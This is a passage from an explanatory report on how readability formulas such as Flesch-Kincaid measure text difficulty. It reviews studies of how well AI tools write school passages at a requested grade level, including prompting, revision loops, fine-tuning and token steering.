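Flesch-Kincaid may exaggerate a trivial difference, or the combination may hide a real one, since it includes measures such as SMOG that don't suit very short texts. Neither study had children read both sets, so the scores can't settle the question. Flesch-Kincaid does show that EGSM uses shorter sentences, shorter words or both.

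Two measures can even rank texts in opposite orders. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025), in *Making Knowledge Accessible*, compared simplified medical abstracts by human experts with versions by two language models, Mistral and Qwen. A lower score means an easier text on both formulas:

| Writer | Dale-Chall | Flesch-Kincaid |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Mistral | 12.3 | 11.8 |
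| Qwen | 12.4 | 11.5 |

Dale-Chall rates the experts' versions almost three grades below the models' versions, while Flesch-Kincaid rates them about one grade above. Sentence length is enough to explain the Flesch-Kincaid result. The experts' sentences averaged 23.4 words and the models' about 20.4, and three extra words per sentence add 1.2 grades. Longer sentences also raise the Dale-Chall score, but the experts used fewer words outside its list of familiar words, which more than offset the difference in sentence length.

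These texts were for adults, but a school comparing two AI tools could easily have the same problem. A company could also try several formulas and advertise the one that favours its product. The fairest approach is to choose a measure that fits the purpose before seeing any scores.

### What a grade 1 story scores

Published first-grade stories often score above 1, the score that should correspond to grade 1. Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Vernacular?*, checked ten first-grade stories from K5 Learning, a popular source of school worksheets. The stories' Flesch-Kincaid grade levels ranged from 0.97 to 3.9, with an average of 2.56. The second-easiest story scored 1.04, so a strict limit of 1.0 would have rejected nine of the ten.

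This is a small sample from one publisher, and some of the stories may really be too hard for first-graders. But it shows why a teacher should check the number against familiar texts before treating it as a grade. A simple way is to use the same software to score ten or twenty texts that the class already reads comfortably, and see where most of them fall. If a first-grade class reads texts that score between 1 and 3, a new story at 2.5 is within its usual range, even if that score suggests second or third grade.

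### Lowering the score without helping the reader

Anyone who knows the formula can lower a score without making the text easier. Take this sentence from an imaginary science lesson:

"Because the sun heats the water, it evaporates."

It has eight words and 13 syllables, and scores about 6.7. Splitting it in two and removing "because" lowers the score to about 4.3:

"The sun heats the water. It evaporates."

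Most of the improvement comes from the extra full stop, which lowers the score by about 1.6 grades. Removing "because" lowers it by another 0.8. But a child who didn't know the word "evaporates" still doesn't know it, and the text no longer says that the heat causes the evaporation, which is what the lesson is meant to teach.

Crossley and colleagues explain that such links help readers build new knowledge, and that traditional formulas ignore them. Flesch-Kincaid ignores word order too, so the nonsense sentence "Evaporates because water, the it heats the sun" also scores 6.7.

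A different edit keeps the cause:

"The sun heats the water, so it dries up."

This sentence is one word longer than the original, yet it scores only 1.0 because "dries up" replaces the four-syllable "evaporates". The simpler wording would be a good choice for a story. In a lesson on the water cycle, the class may need to learn "evaporates", so it would be better to keep the word and explain it.

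Shorter sentences can help, especially when the original is long and tangled. Cardon and Doğruöz found that people rated simplified sentences as slightly simpler if they had fewer connecting words. The correlation was weak (−0.17), and the raters were judging how simple a sentence seemed rather than trying to learn science from it. If an edit removes a "because", "so" or "although", someone should check that the reader can still follow the reasoning.

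### Why English formulas fail in other languages

The numbers in the Flesch-Kincaid formula come from English texts and English-speaking readers. Everyday words are longer in many other languages, so ordinary writing in them scores as difficult. An extra 0.3 syllables per word adds 3.5 grades to the score, even if every child in the class knows the words.

*Reading in COVID-19 Pandemic Times*, a study of Portuguese elementary school pupils, shows how researchers try to get round the problem. They had no readability formula for Portuguese, so they used a version of Flesch's reading-ease formula adapted for Spanish, which has a similar mix of short and long words. English Flesch subtracts 84.6 points for each syllable in the average word, while the Spanish version subtracts about 60. (The study describes its syllable figure as an average per word, but the reported scores make sense only if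 it is a count per 100 words.)

One of the third-grade texts scored 83.1, which counts as easy. A text would get about that score if it averaged 1.9 syllables per word and 8.2 words per sentence. On the English formula, a text with those averages would score about 38, not far above the 32 that Flesch gave the *Harvard Law Review*, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade level would be 10.

Adapting a formula can correct its scale, but the formula may still rank texts badly, as with the Slovene textbooks in Thieffry and Martinc's table. Grossman and Chen found similar problems with Greek textbooks using Lix, a formula based on sentence length and long words. Its correlation with the textbooks' levels was only 0.16 for language books and 0.37 for history books. An adapted Flesch formula did better on French sentences, reaching 0.74, almost as good as their combined method.

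A teacher working in another language should therefore look for a formula tested on school texts in that language. If there isn't one, a language model may be the better option, especially if the prompt includes an example from each grade. Models that support the language well are the safest choice. In the Slovene tests without examples, the three models whose developers describe them as multilingual ranked the textbooks more accurately than the two trained mainly on English.

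### What a score is good for

Despite these weaknesses, formulas have advantages that are hard to replace. They cost almost nothing, score thousands of texts in seconds and always give the same text the same score. Anyone can check the calculation and see which sentence or word raised the score, whereas a model's explanation of its rating may not be the real reason for it.

A reading-level score is useful for deciding what to read first. Suppose a school has 500 AI-generated passages for grade 3 and a teacher has time to read 50. If texts that the class reads comfortably score between 2 and 4, the teacher can start with passages that score 7 or 8, which are more likely to have long sentences or difficult vocabulary. It is also worth reading a few low-scoring passages, in case choppy sentences or missing explanations lowered their scores.

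A score can also show that a tool's output has changed. If its grade 3 passages averaged 3 last month and average 6 now, somebody should find out why. For a single passage, a difference of one grade means very little, and if editing lowers the score, somebody should reread the new version before approving it. Someone who knows what the class can understand needs to read a passage and decide whether to give it to a child. Some evaluators give that reader a set of questions to answer alongside the score.

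## Whether AI tools write at the grade they are asked for

A teacher who asks an AI tool for a third-grade passage often gets one that is too hard. Researchers check this by requesting text for a specific grade, measuring its reading level and comparing the two.

In 2023, models were much better at making a text easier or harder than at hitting a set level. For *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?*, Farajidizaji, Raina and Gales (2023) asked ChatGPT and Llama-2 to rewrite each excerpt in CLEAR, the collection that teachers had compared in pairs, at eight levels from fifth grade to university graduate. Each level matched a band of Flesch's reading-ease score. ChatGPT got the eight versions into nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 87.5%, where 100% is perfect. But only 23% of its versions fell in the right band, or 24% if it rewrote each text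 twice. Returning the original text for all eight levels would have scored 12.5%, because an unchanged text is right for one band out of eight. ChatGPT typically missed by about 19 points, enough to turn a request for seventh grade into a text for grades 10 to 12.

### Passages for grades 1 to 9

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Tools Generate Text That is Useful for Reading Practice?* (2025), Linling Shen and four colleagues ran a test closer to what teachers do. They tried six tools, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. Only one, Diffit, was made for teachers. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?*, the researchers requested passages for grades 3 and 9, and at both levels the text came out several grades too hard. They measured the difficulty with both Lexile and Coh-Metrix, so the result doesn't depend on a single measure.

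Shen told Schwartz that newer models are more accurate, provided the prompt is detailed. In her prompts, she specifies the grade and how often certain words should appear, and asks for definitions of some words. She called the outcome "decent" and much better than the result of simply asking for a grade-level text. Shen is a specialist who writes long prompts, so a teacher who types one line may not get the same improvement. She also said that the passages still don't always sound natural, and that they can confuse young readers by using too many pronouns. A child who reads "he gave it to him" has to work out who gave what to whom, even though every word is easy.

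*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Generating Expository Elementary Science Text*, presented at a conference in April 2026, covers younger children. Four models (Claude 3.7, ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek) wrote about sound waves for grade 1, tornadoes for grade 3 and the solar system for grade 5. Each model wrote two versions on each topic, one with pictures and one without, for a total of 24 texts. The prompts specified a length, a Lexile level and alignment with the American Next Generation Science Standards.

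None of the models produced a suitable first-grade text. All of them exceeded the length limit, Gemini by 46 to 67%. Extra length makes a text harder for a child who reads slowly, but Flesch-Kincaid scores don't reflect length because the formula uses only averages. DeepSeek stayed closest to the expected difficulty across the three grades, while ChatGPT had particular trouble with grade 1.

The first-grade result is more convincing than the ranking of the models. All eight first-grade texts missed the requested grade, whereas the ranking depends on two texts per model at each grade. But all eight were about sound waves, so we can't tell from this test whether the models struggle to write for six-year-olds or only to explain sound waves to them. They might have done better with an easier topic.

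### Answers to pupils' questions

Children also ask AI tools questions directly. In *EDUADAPT*, Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed (2025) built a set of 47,734 questions with reference answers, about half of them multiple-choice. The questions cover nine subjects, mostly sciences, and four grade bands: 1–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–12. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and then graded its own work, and the researchers kept fewer than a third of the original 166,000.

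They tested nine freely available models on a fifth of the set, telling each model which grade it was writing for. Three larger models then scored the open-ended answers from 1 to 10 on five criteria. All nine models did worst for grades 1–2 and best for grades 9–12. The table shows the strongest and the weakest.

| Model | Grades 1–2 | Grades 3–5 | Grades 6–8 | Grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
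| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.2 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Naeem and colleagues read 60 answers themselves and found that Mistral's answers for grades 1 to 5 used simple language that suited the age group. The main faults in these answers were invented facts and digressions. Mistral got 86% of multiple-choice questions right for both the youngest and the oldest band, but it had more trouble explaining a subject simply without making things up.

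The quality of the question-and-answer pairs may explain part of the gap. Three reviewers with experience of educational content rated about 1,000 of the pairs, and those for grades 1–2 averaged 7.7 out of 10, against 8.9 for grades 9–12. A model could lose marks for differing from a weak reference answer. EduAdapt is still useful evidence that models perform worst for the youngest pupils, but its scores combine reading level with accuracy and relevance. It also tested only small and medium-sized models, the largest with 24 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), so it doesn't show how the best commercial models would do.

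### Two companies that sell these tools

QuestionWell and MagicSchool both sell AI tools that write texts for schools, and both have published tests of how well such tools write at the grade requested. QuestionWell's results favour its own method over MagicSchool's product. MagicSchool published its report after an outside test found problems with that product.

*Toward Grade-Aligned Educational Text Generation with Training-Free Readability Steering*, by Bialik and Cummings for QuestionWell, used 30 prompts for grades 3 to 12. Twenty asked for a new passage on a topic such as photosynthesis, the Roman Republic or fractions. The other ten asked for an easier version of a grade 7 to 12 text, with the same facts. The researchers scored each result with Flesch-Kincaid and calculated the grade error, the gap between the grade requested and the grade measured.

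| Tool | Average grade error | Within half a grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.83 | 4 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.83 | 3 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| MagicSchool | 2.55 | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.31 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest error in the table, even though it is a small, free model released well before the others. This result somewhat overstates its accuracy, because it is the best of 12 combinations of model and settings. But it suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at writing at the requested grade.

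These errors are averages of absolute values, so they don't show whether the passages were too hard or too easy. For example, if a tool answers two requests for grade 5 with passages at grades 3 and 7, its average error is two grades, although one passage is too easy and the other too hard. *What Does Reading Level Actually Mean?* describes a test by QuestionWell in which AI text came out about two grades too high on average, and the AI never warned the user that the level might be wrong.

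The benchmark also counts every grade of error equally. A twelfth-grade history passage that scores 9 and a third-grade passage that scores 6 both have an error of 3, but the first may simply be clear writing that suits twelfth-graders, while the second could be useless to the class. The formula is accurate only to within about a grade, so the share of passages within half a grade of the target matters less than the average errors, which are nearly two grades or more.

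In MagicSchool's account, *How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool* (Rohlfs and O'Keefe, 2026), an unnamed third party gave 100 third-grade prompts to the company's Informational Texts tool and found that 66% of the passages were on grade. This included 87% of the 60 social studies passages but only 35% of the 40 science passages.

MagicSchool then ran about 12,000 evaluations of its own. It ran the same 100 cases through nine of its tools, using three versions of the prompt and repeating each several times. Rohlfs and O'Keefe concluded that the outside findings were "directionally correct", but that the Informational Texts tool was one of the company's weaker ones. Other tools, meant for pupils, wrote at the requested grade 70 to 100% of the time. Most passages above the requested grade were only one grade band too high.

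MagicSchool deserves credit for repeating the unflattering numbers. But the better results for its other tools are less reassuring than they sound, because a teacher who wants a passage about volcanoes will naturally choose the tool for informational texts. The company has since changed its instructions to the model and reports higher scores.

### Why the two results don't compare

In QuestionWell's test, 20% of MagicSchool's passages came within one grade of the target. In the outside test, 66% were on grade. The two figures measure different things, so they could both be right.

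QuestionWell used a formula and a single target number. The outside tester and MagicSchool used a rubric (a list of criteria for judging a text) from the organisation Learning Commons. Learning Commons' *Grade Level Appropriateness* page describes its current evaluator, which places a text in a grade band. The evaluator takes into account the text's Flesch-Kincaid score, how it is organised, how abstract its language is, whether it states its purpose, and how much a pupil of that age would already know about the subject.

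A grade band is much easier to hit than a single grade. If a band covers grades 3 to 5, a grade 5 passage counts as on grade for a third-grade request, but under the Flesch-Kincaid formula it is off by two grades. The rubric can also be stricter than the formula, because a passage of short, simple sentences can get the right Flesch-Kincaid score and still fail the rubric if readers need to know what a molecule is to understand it.

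The evaluator is a language model with instructions, and Learning Commons warns that a different model or different settings will produce different results. The requests also differed, since the outside test used one MagicSchool tool and one grade, whereas QuestionWell asked for ten grades and included rewriting. To compare the two companies fairly, a tester, preferably one who sells neither product, would need to give both products the same prompts and score the results with both measures. QuestionWell's *Your AI Tool Promised Grade Level Reading. Did You Check?* compares the company's product with Gemini and MagicSchool at five grades, but it is the company's own marketing, so it can't settle which product performs better.

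### Why one passage per prompt misleads

A model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a third-grade passage one time and a fifth-grade passage the next. Rohlfs and O'Keefe are right to stress this, though they have an interest in doing so because it makes a bad result look less serious.

Suppose one tool writes at the requested grade 80% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, and a teacher tries each once. The better tool will succeed and the worse one fail 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4), and the reverse will happen 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6). The other 56% of the time, both succeed or both fail, and the teacher learns nothing about which is better. A salesperson's demonstration is even less informative, because the salesperson can choose which passage to show.

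An average over many prompts can still be sound with only one passage per prompt. The gap between 35% in science and 87% in social studies is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain why Gemini 3 Pro had ten passages within a grade of the target and GPT-5.4 had seven.

Even a large test with one passage per prompt can't show which prompts are unreliable. If a prompt about magnets fails once, a teacher doesn't know whether it fails three times in ten or every time. Running it again will probably help if it fails three times in ten, but if it fails every time, the teacher needs a different prompt or a passage by a human writer. Running each prompt five or ten times distinguishes these cases and takes little effort. Testers also have to repeat the test when a company replaces the model behind its tool, since a new model may write differently.

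### Why the text tends to come out too hard

QuestionWell blames the difficult writing that models are trained on. The company cites a 2025 study in which text from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini scored at grade levels between 11.4 and 12.1, close to the end of high school. Naeem and colleagues sorted about 122,000 Wikipedia passages by grade and found that only about 14% suited grades 1 to 5. Wikipedia is just one source, and a language model did the sorting, but a developer who wants to train a model on more writing for seven-year-olds would have to look elsewhere.

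Newer models may have the same tendency. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, six models answered questions about a bone disease of the hip. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model in the school tests above, gave the easiest English answers, with a median Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.9. These were medical answers for adults, so they don't show how closely the model would follow a request for grade 3, but they do suggest that it would have to write far below its default level to meet one.

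Farajidizaji and colleagues found that when a model rewrote texts, the difficulty of each new version still depended on the difficulty of the original, even when the prompt asked for the same level. A teacher who adapts an encyclopedia article and a magazine story for the same class may therefore find that the article is still harder.

Rohlfs and O'Keefe attribute the low score for science passages to the specialised terms that come with the standards. A few such terms can greatly raise the grade a formula gives. A 100-word passage about butterflies that uses "metamorphosis" five times scores 2.4 grades higher than the same passage with "change" in its place. A science passage can also lose marks on the rubric for how much subject knowledge it demands.

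Models also use more academic vocabulary than they need to. In the April 2026 study of science texts, every model except Claude used much more of it than the norm. All four wrote on the same topics, so the topics can't have required the other three to use so much.

A passage for grade 8 can turn out too easy or too hard, but hardly any passage is too easy for the first months of grade 1, so nearly every miss there is too hard. This suggests that success should rise steadily with the grade requested, as it does in EduAdapt. Results for medical leaflets follow that pattern less closely. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* reviews studies in which models rewrote leaflets to a set level. GPT-4 succeeded in 2 of 7 attempts at fifth grade, 8 of 12 at sixth and 2 of 6 at eighth. With so few attempts, the differences may be due to chance.

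Naming a grade in the prompt also gives the model no way to check its own work. The model doesn't count syllables as it writes unless a developer adds software to count them. Bialik and Cummings reduced the error in four smaller models by adding such software.

### Practice passages for beginning readers

A decodable passage has a stricter target than a grade, because children should be able to sound out almost every word with the patterns they have learned so far. Reading-level formulas are no help with this. Take a class that has learned single consonants and short vowels, and compare these two sentences:

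"Dad got ten big bugs."

"Dad caught eight new bees."

Each sentence has five one-syllable words, so both have a Flesch-Kincaid score of −1.8. The class can sound out every word of the first sentence but only "Dad" in the second, so the first is 100% decodable and the second 20%.

Shen and colleagues found that the general tools included the phonics patterns they requested, but according to Schwartz, the passages were often stilted and contained words of several syllables that could defeat a beginner. Julie Highsmith and her colleagues in Florida had similar trouble with chatbots, which used patterns their pupils hadn't mastered. A story for practising the short "a" might include "cat" and "hat" but also "adventure". To prevent this, a tool has to leave out every pattern the class hasn't reached, so it must know the order in which that class's phonics programme teaches them. Programmes differ,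 so a passage that works in one classroom may be too hard in another.

Several companies have built tools around this requirement. LitLab's *AI and the Science of Reading* says that the company's stories are on average more than 85% decodable for the programme a school uses, compared with about 10% for stories from ChatGPT. LitLab has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells the stories. The gap must also depend on the prompt and the lesson. Early in the year, when a class knows only a handful of patterns, almost any ordinary sentence will score badly. Giving ChatGPT a list of the patterns taught so far would make the comparison fairer. At 85%, a 100-word story can still have 15 words that a child can't sound out, though the teacher may have taught some of them, such as "the", as whole words.

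*AI-Generated Decodable Texts*, another conference study from April 2026, looked at three of the specialised products: Ello, LitLab and Project Read. The researchers drew up a rubric with 24 criteria. Ten covered sounding out words, five covered meaning, four covered whether the text suited the child's culture, and five covered how the product chose and ordered texts. They filled it in nine times, which gave 216 scores.

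The products did better on letters and sounds than on meaning. Long words and words with more than one meaning appeared often, without any help for the reader. A beginner who sounds out "bat" may still picture the animal when the story is about baseball. The labels were also very broad, so a text marked "long vowels" could include spellings that a class won't cover for months. Most of the products had only a few texts for each pattern, although the main reason for using AI here is to provide plenty of practice.

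The researchers judged three products from only nine completed rubrics, and they are developing a tool of their own, the AI Reading Enhancer. But their criticisms are specific enough for a teacher to check in a couple of minutes, by underlining every word in a passage that the class can't yet sound out and then asking whether the story makes sense.

Some products choose from a bank of finished texts, while others write a new one for each child. In *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, 2025), X. Christine Wang, who leads the AI Reading Enhancer project, says that a bank makes quality control easier but gives children texts that are less customised. With a bank, someone can read every story before a child sees it. Her tool is meant to write on the spot, so there would be no time to check each story first unless a teacher stepped in.

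Teachers who write their own prompts can check the text as they go. ASCD's *How to Create Custom Decodable Texts in Minutes* estimates that the whole process takes someone with practice about ten minutes, half of it for the teacher's own edits. That is slower than pressing a button but much faster than writing the story from scratch. The psycholinguist Maryellen MacDonald told Schwartz that many schools don't have a large supply of decodable books. If children would otherwise read only single words, she is inclined to see even imperfect AI passages as a short-term gain.

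## Bringing a text to the right grade

A teacher who gets a passage at the wrong grade level can write a more specific prompt or have the model revise the passage until it scores at the right one. A developer can also retrain the model or change how it chooses words. These methods can bring a score much closer to the target, but a passage that reaches the target may have lost facts or changed their meaning.

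### Setting limits in the prompt

A request for "a grade 2 passage" leaves the model to work out what grade 2 writing looks like. A prompt can be more explicit about sentence length and vocabulary. Rohlfs and O'Keefe published the limits that MagicSchool added to its standing instructions in 2026:

| Grades | Words per sentence | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| K–2 | 8 to 10 | preferably words of one syllable |
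| 3–5 | 12 to 15 | limited use of longer words |
| 6–8 | 18 to 20 | no limit given |
| 9–12 | standard academic prose | standard academic prose |

These limits work with the Flesch-Kincaid formula as long as the words are short. Nine-word sentences with an average of 1.2 syllables per word score 2.1, and 14-word sentences with an average of 1.25 score 4.6. The limit for grades 6 to 8 covers only sentence length, so it controls the score less well. With 19-word sentences, a text scores 8 if its words average 1.37 syllables, but 9.5 if they average 1.5. A seventh-grade teacher would benefit from adding a limit on long words.

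None of these limits covers definitions, which the researcher Linling Shen asks for in her own prompts. Someone should check the definitions a model writes, because *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) reports that simplified language makes them less sensitive to a word's different senses, so a child reading about electricity could get a definition of "current" that only fits a river.

Rohlfs and O'Keefe show the improvement from MagicSchool's limits only in bar charts, so its size is hard to judge. Other tests suggest that limits in a prompt are unreliable on their own. *Classroom AI* tested 54 prompts, which combined six grade levels with nine maximum sentence lengths, from 4 to 20 words, and asked for vocabulary suited to the grade. No prompt consistently produced text at the intended level.

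Asking for a particular score doesn't work well either. *Combining Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation with LLMs for Reading Content Recommendations* (Kim and Maciag, 2026) gave three models 30 questions, each with a Flesch-Kincaid target between 2 and 12. Only about 10% of the answers matched the target grade exactly, and nearly half were within two grades of it. The models also received relevant information from a web search, which made their answers much more faithful to the facts supplied, according to a model judge. But Kim and Maciag point out that this information can also introduce long technical terms, which raise the score.

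### Adding the curriculum to the prompt

A passage at the right reading level may still not teach what the class is supposed to learn. In *COGENT*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a longer prompt to address both reading level and curriculum in elementary science. They divided the Next Generation Science Standards for grades 1 to 5 into 29 science concepts and 79 core ideas, and linked each core idea to what pupils should be able to do in each grade. For example, the concept "Matter and Its Interactions" includes the idea that matter has observable properties, and second-graders should be able to use those properties to classify materials.

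The model first turns a core idea into a question that might interest a child, such as "Why do turtles have hard shells?" It then writes a passage about the question from a prompt that includes the concept, core idea and learning outcome. To control the reading level, the prompt specifies a Flesch-Kincaid score that matches the grade. It also sets a length of 100 words for grade 1, rising by 100 words per grade to 500 for grade 5.

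Liu and colleagues compared this with a plain prompt that gave only the grade, the length and the question. Three models wrote passages with both prompts, and a model judge rated them out of 5. The curriculum prompt raised the average rating for alignment with the curriculum from 4.08 to 4.62, while comprehensibility hardly changed (4.76 against 4.81). The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the three models that wrote the passages, so some of the passages it rated were its own.

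In grades 1 and 2, the plain prompt produced passages about 2.5 grades too hard, and the curriculum prompt came much closer to the target. But the curriculum may not have caused the improvement, because only the curriculum prompt also mentioned Flesch-Kincaid. A third prompt with the Flesch-Kincaid line but no curriculum would have shown which addition made the difference.

Six elementary science teachers, each with more than ten years' experience, also compared 15 passages. For each grade, they read one by a human writer, one from the plain prompt and one from the curriculum prompt. They rated the passages from the curriculum prompt highest for both alignment and comprehensibility. This is encouraging, but one passage of each kind per grade is a very small sample, and no children took part.

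In a set of passages about bird migration, the extra information helped the model address the grade 3 standard, which asks pupils to judge a solution to a problem that arises when an environment changes. The passage written with the plain prompt explained that birds migrate to find food and warmth, but did not mention such a problem. The curriculum prompt led the model to add that people have built houses and cities where birds used to rest, and that some cities turn off bright lights at night to help them, which gives the class a solution to discuss.

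### Measuring and revising in a loop

Software can measure a finished passage and send it back to the model for changes. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, built a system that works like this:

1. The model writes a passage, or the user supplies one. For new passages at the easiest level, the software asks for 40% more words than the user wants, because models tended to write too little.
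2. The software averages the grades from four readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, and checks whether the result falls within a target band, such as grades 6 to 8.
3. If it doesn't, the model replaces difficult words, changes the sentence structure or does both.
4. The software rejects the edit if it removes too much of the original content or fails to bring the score closer to the target.
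5. The process repeats until the passage reaches the band or has gone through five rounds.

With a single prompt, models hit the target band 21.1 to 31.6% of the time, depending on the model. With the editing loop, models hit it 92.5 to 98.8% of the time, after fewer than two rounds of edits on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models wrote from scratch in the single-prompt test and adapted existing passages in the loop. But the two models used in both tests did much better in the loop, with GPT-5 mini going from 31.6 to 92.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 21.1 to 98.8%.

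The lowest band was grades 6 to 8, so these figures don't show whether the loop could produce a text for a seven-year-old. *Evaluating GenAI for Simplifying Texts for Education* (Day, Cirica and colleagues, 2025) tested a loop at a lower level with GPT-4. One copy of the model chose words and phrases to keep, another rewrote the text, a program calculated the Flesch-Kincaid score, and a third copy suggested changes. The researchers started with grade 12 passages and aimed for 4.5, the middle of grade 4. The loop's versions averaged 5.3, compared with 6.9 for a single prompt. The loop took more than four minutes on average, although newer models may be faster.

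A loop also needs protection against shortcuts. One easy way to lower a score is to delete the difficult parts. *RLDE* (2026), which describes an editing system that learns from rewards for readable text, therefore subtracts points for lost meaning and for making the text much shorter. Zhou and colleagues calculate a fidelity score for each edit:

Fidelity = 0.45 × (share of names kept) + 0.35 × (share of numbers kept) + 0.20 × (share of keywords kept)

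An edit needs a fidelity score of at least 0.72, or 0.85 in some cases, to be accepted. The lower threshold is lenient for a school text, because an edit that kept every name and number but lost every keyword would score 0.80 and pass. A passage about the water cycle could lose both "evaporation" and "condensation", the words the lesson is meant to teach. The accepted passages averaged 0.92 to 0.93, well above the minimum.

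The score also can't detect when an edit changes a fact. Zhou and colleagues give the example of changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", which passes because the number is still there. They suggest adding a separate check for factual consistency, but they haven't tested one.

A teacher can run a simple version of this loop by hand. After scoring a passage with a readability calculator, the teacher can ask the model to revise only the longest sentences and hardest words, because small edits are easier to check than a complete rewrite. The teacher can then compare the two versions.

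### Training a model for each level

Fine-tuning can make a model write at a certain level by default, so that it depends less on the prompt. *Classroom AI* trained six versions of GPT-4o mini, one for each level. To create the training data, models wrote questions on 54 subjects, from literature to physical education, and Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, answered them using the 54 prompts described above. Because the prompts were unreliable, *Classroom AI* sorted the answers by their measured level instead of the level requested. This produced about 1.29 million pairs of questions and answers, but only about 72,000 at the lowest level, grades 1 and 2.

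They sorted the answers with seven readability formulas in three groups:

- **Lists of familiar words:** Dale-Chall and Spache.
- **Average word and sentence length:** Flesch reading ease, Flesch-Kincaid and Coleman-Liau, which counts letters instead of syllables.
- **Words of three or more syllables:** Linsear Write and Gunning Fog, both of which also take sentence length into account.

Each group gives the text one of the six levels, using the lowest if its formulas disagree. The text's final level is the one that at least two groups give, or the middle one if all three differ. This method tends to rate texts as easy. Spache and Flesch-Kincaid alone could place a text in grades 1 and 2 even if the other five formulas all placed it higher.

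Fine-tuning helped most at the youngest level, grades 1 and 2. Across four sets of questions, GPT-4o mini's answers matched that level between 0.05% and 8% of the time with a prompt alone, and 47% to 67% of the time after fine-tuning. The average improvement across all six levels was about 36 percentage points. After fine-tuning, between a third and just over half of the answers for the youngest pupils still missed their level.

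The researchers also checked the results with the Automated Readability Index, which they hadn't used to sort the training data. On a scale from 1 (grades 1 and 2) to 6 (adults), the answers for the youngest pupils fell from between 2.7 and 3.5 to between 1.2 and 1.4. This check is useful but not fully independent, because the index also depends on word and sentence length. In addition, 108 adults ranked six answers to the same question by difficulty, and about 88% of pairs in their rankings matched the intended order (Kendall's tau of 0.76).

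The evidence that the answers stayed accurate is weaker. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the original on multiple-choice science questions, but a model can pick the right option and still explain it badly. The survey's "accuracy" question asked only whether the answer consistently answered the question, so a clear, relevant answer that was false could have received full marks.

The model for the youngest pupils sometimes replaced "atmosphere" with "air". That works in an explanation of why the sky is blue, but not in a lesson on the layers of the atmosphere. Some ideas are also difficult even in simple words. One participant gave the lowest mark for comprehensibility to a clearly written answer about a technical part of computer networking, because young children would struggle with the concept itself.

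### Steering the choice of words

Bialik and Cummings leave the model as it is and intervene while it writes. At each step, a model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. QuestionWell's method adjusts these scores to bring the text's Flesch-Kincaid grade closer to the target:

New score = original score + λ × clip(s, −c, c) × I(|e| > τ)

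- **e** is the current error, which is the grade of the text so far minus the requested grade.
- **τ** is the tolerance. I(|e| > τ) equals 1 if the error is larger than the tolerance and 0 if it isn't, so the method leaves the scores alone while the text is close enough to the target.
- **s** is an estimate of how much a token would reduce the error. The software looks three tokens ahead to calculate it. If the token would make the error worse, s is negative.
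- **clip** keeps s between −c and c, so that one extreme estimate can't take over. Bialik and Cummings set c to 1.5.
- **λ** controls the strength of the adjustment. They set it to 4.

Suppose the target is grade 3 and the text so far scores 5. The error is 2, so a tolerance of 0.5 would switch the steering on. The model gives "enormous" a score of 6 and "big" a score of 5, which normally makes "enormous" about 2.7 times as likely. If "big" would reduce the error by 0.4 and "enormous" would increase it by 0.3, the new scores are:

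"big": 5 + 4 × 0.4 = 6.6

"enormous": 6 + 4 × (−0.3) = 4.8

"Big" is now about six times as likely as "enormous".

Bialik and Cummings tested this on four freely available models at three randomness settings, using the 30 prompts from their comparison of AI tools. The average grade error fell from 1.945 to 0.649. This slightly overstates the improvement, because they picked the best of three tolerances for each combination of model and setting. With a tolerance of zero for every combination, the error was 0.671. The best run, with Mistral Small 24B, had an average error of 0.233 and put every passage within one grade of its target.

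The main drawback is speed. The best run for each model took between 2.9 and 6 times as long as normal writing. A tolerance of one grade reduced the average running time to about 2.5 times normal, but raised the error to 0.93. Length could also be a problem. The best run with Mistral 7B produced passages that averaged 173% of the requested length, so a request for 300 words would return more than 500 on average. Teachers can't add this kind of steering to an ordinary chatbot, because it needs access to the model's token scores.

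The formula also controls only the average for the whole passage, so a difficult first paragraph followed by a very easy second one could hit the target exactly. The steering weakens as the text grows, because each new word changes the average less. Anyone using this method should also score each paragraph separately.

Strengthening an instruction doesn't necessarily have the same effect as steering by the grade-level score. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes a way to make a model follow its instructions more strongly as it writes. When the model OLMo took on the persona of a six-year-old, its essays scored 7.65 and 6.20 at two strengths, against a target of grade 2.

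### Scoring a text with the formula that shaped it

Bialik and Cummings use Flesch-Kincaid both to steer the text and to judge the result. A small error therefore shows that they can control the score, but not that children find the text easier. Zhou and colleagues' loop has the same problem, and they admit that their success rates are "close to tautological" as evidence about difficulty.

A text can satisfy one readability formula and fail another. Liu and colleagues cite a grade 2 passage about plant roots that scores exactly 2.0 on Flesch-Kincaid but 4.1 on the Automated Readability Index and 6.1 on Coleman-Liau. A tool that adjusted texts using only Flesch-Kincaid would treat this passage as a perfect match for grade 2.

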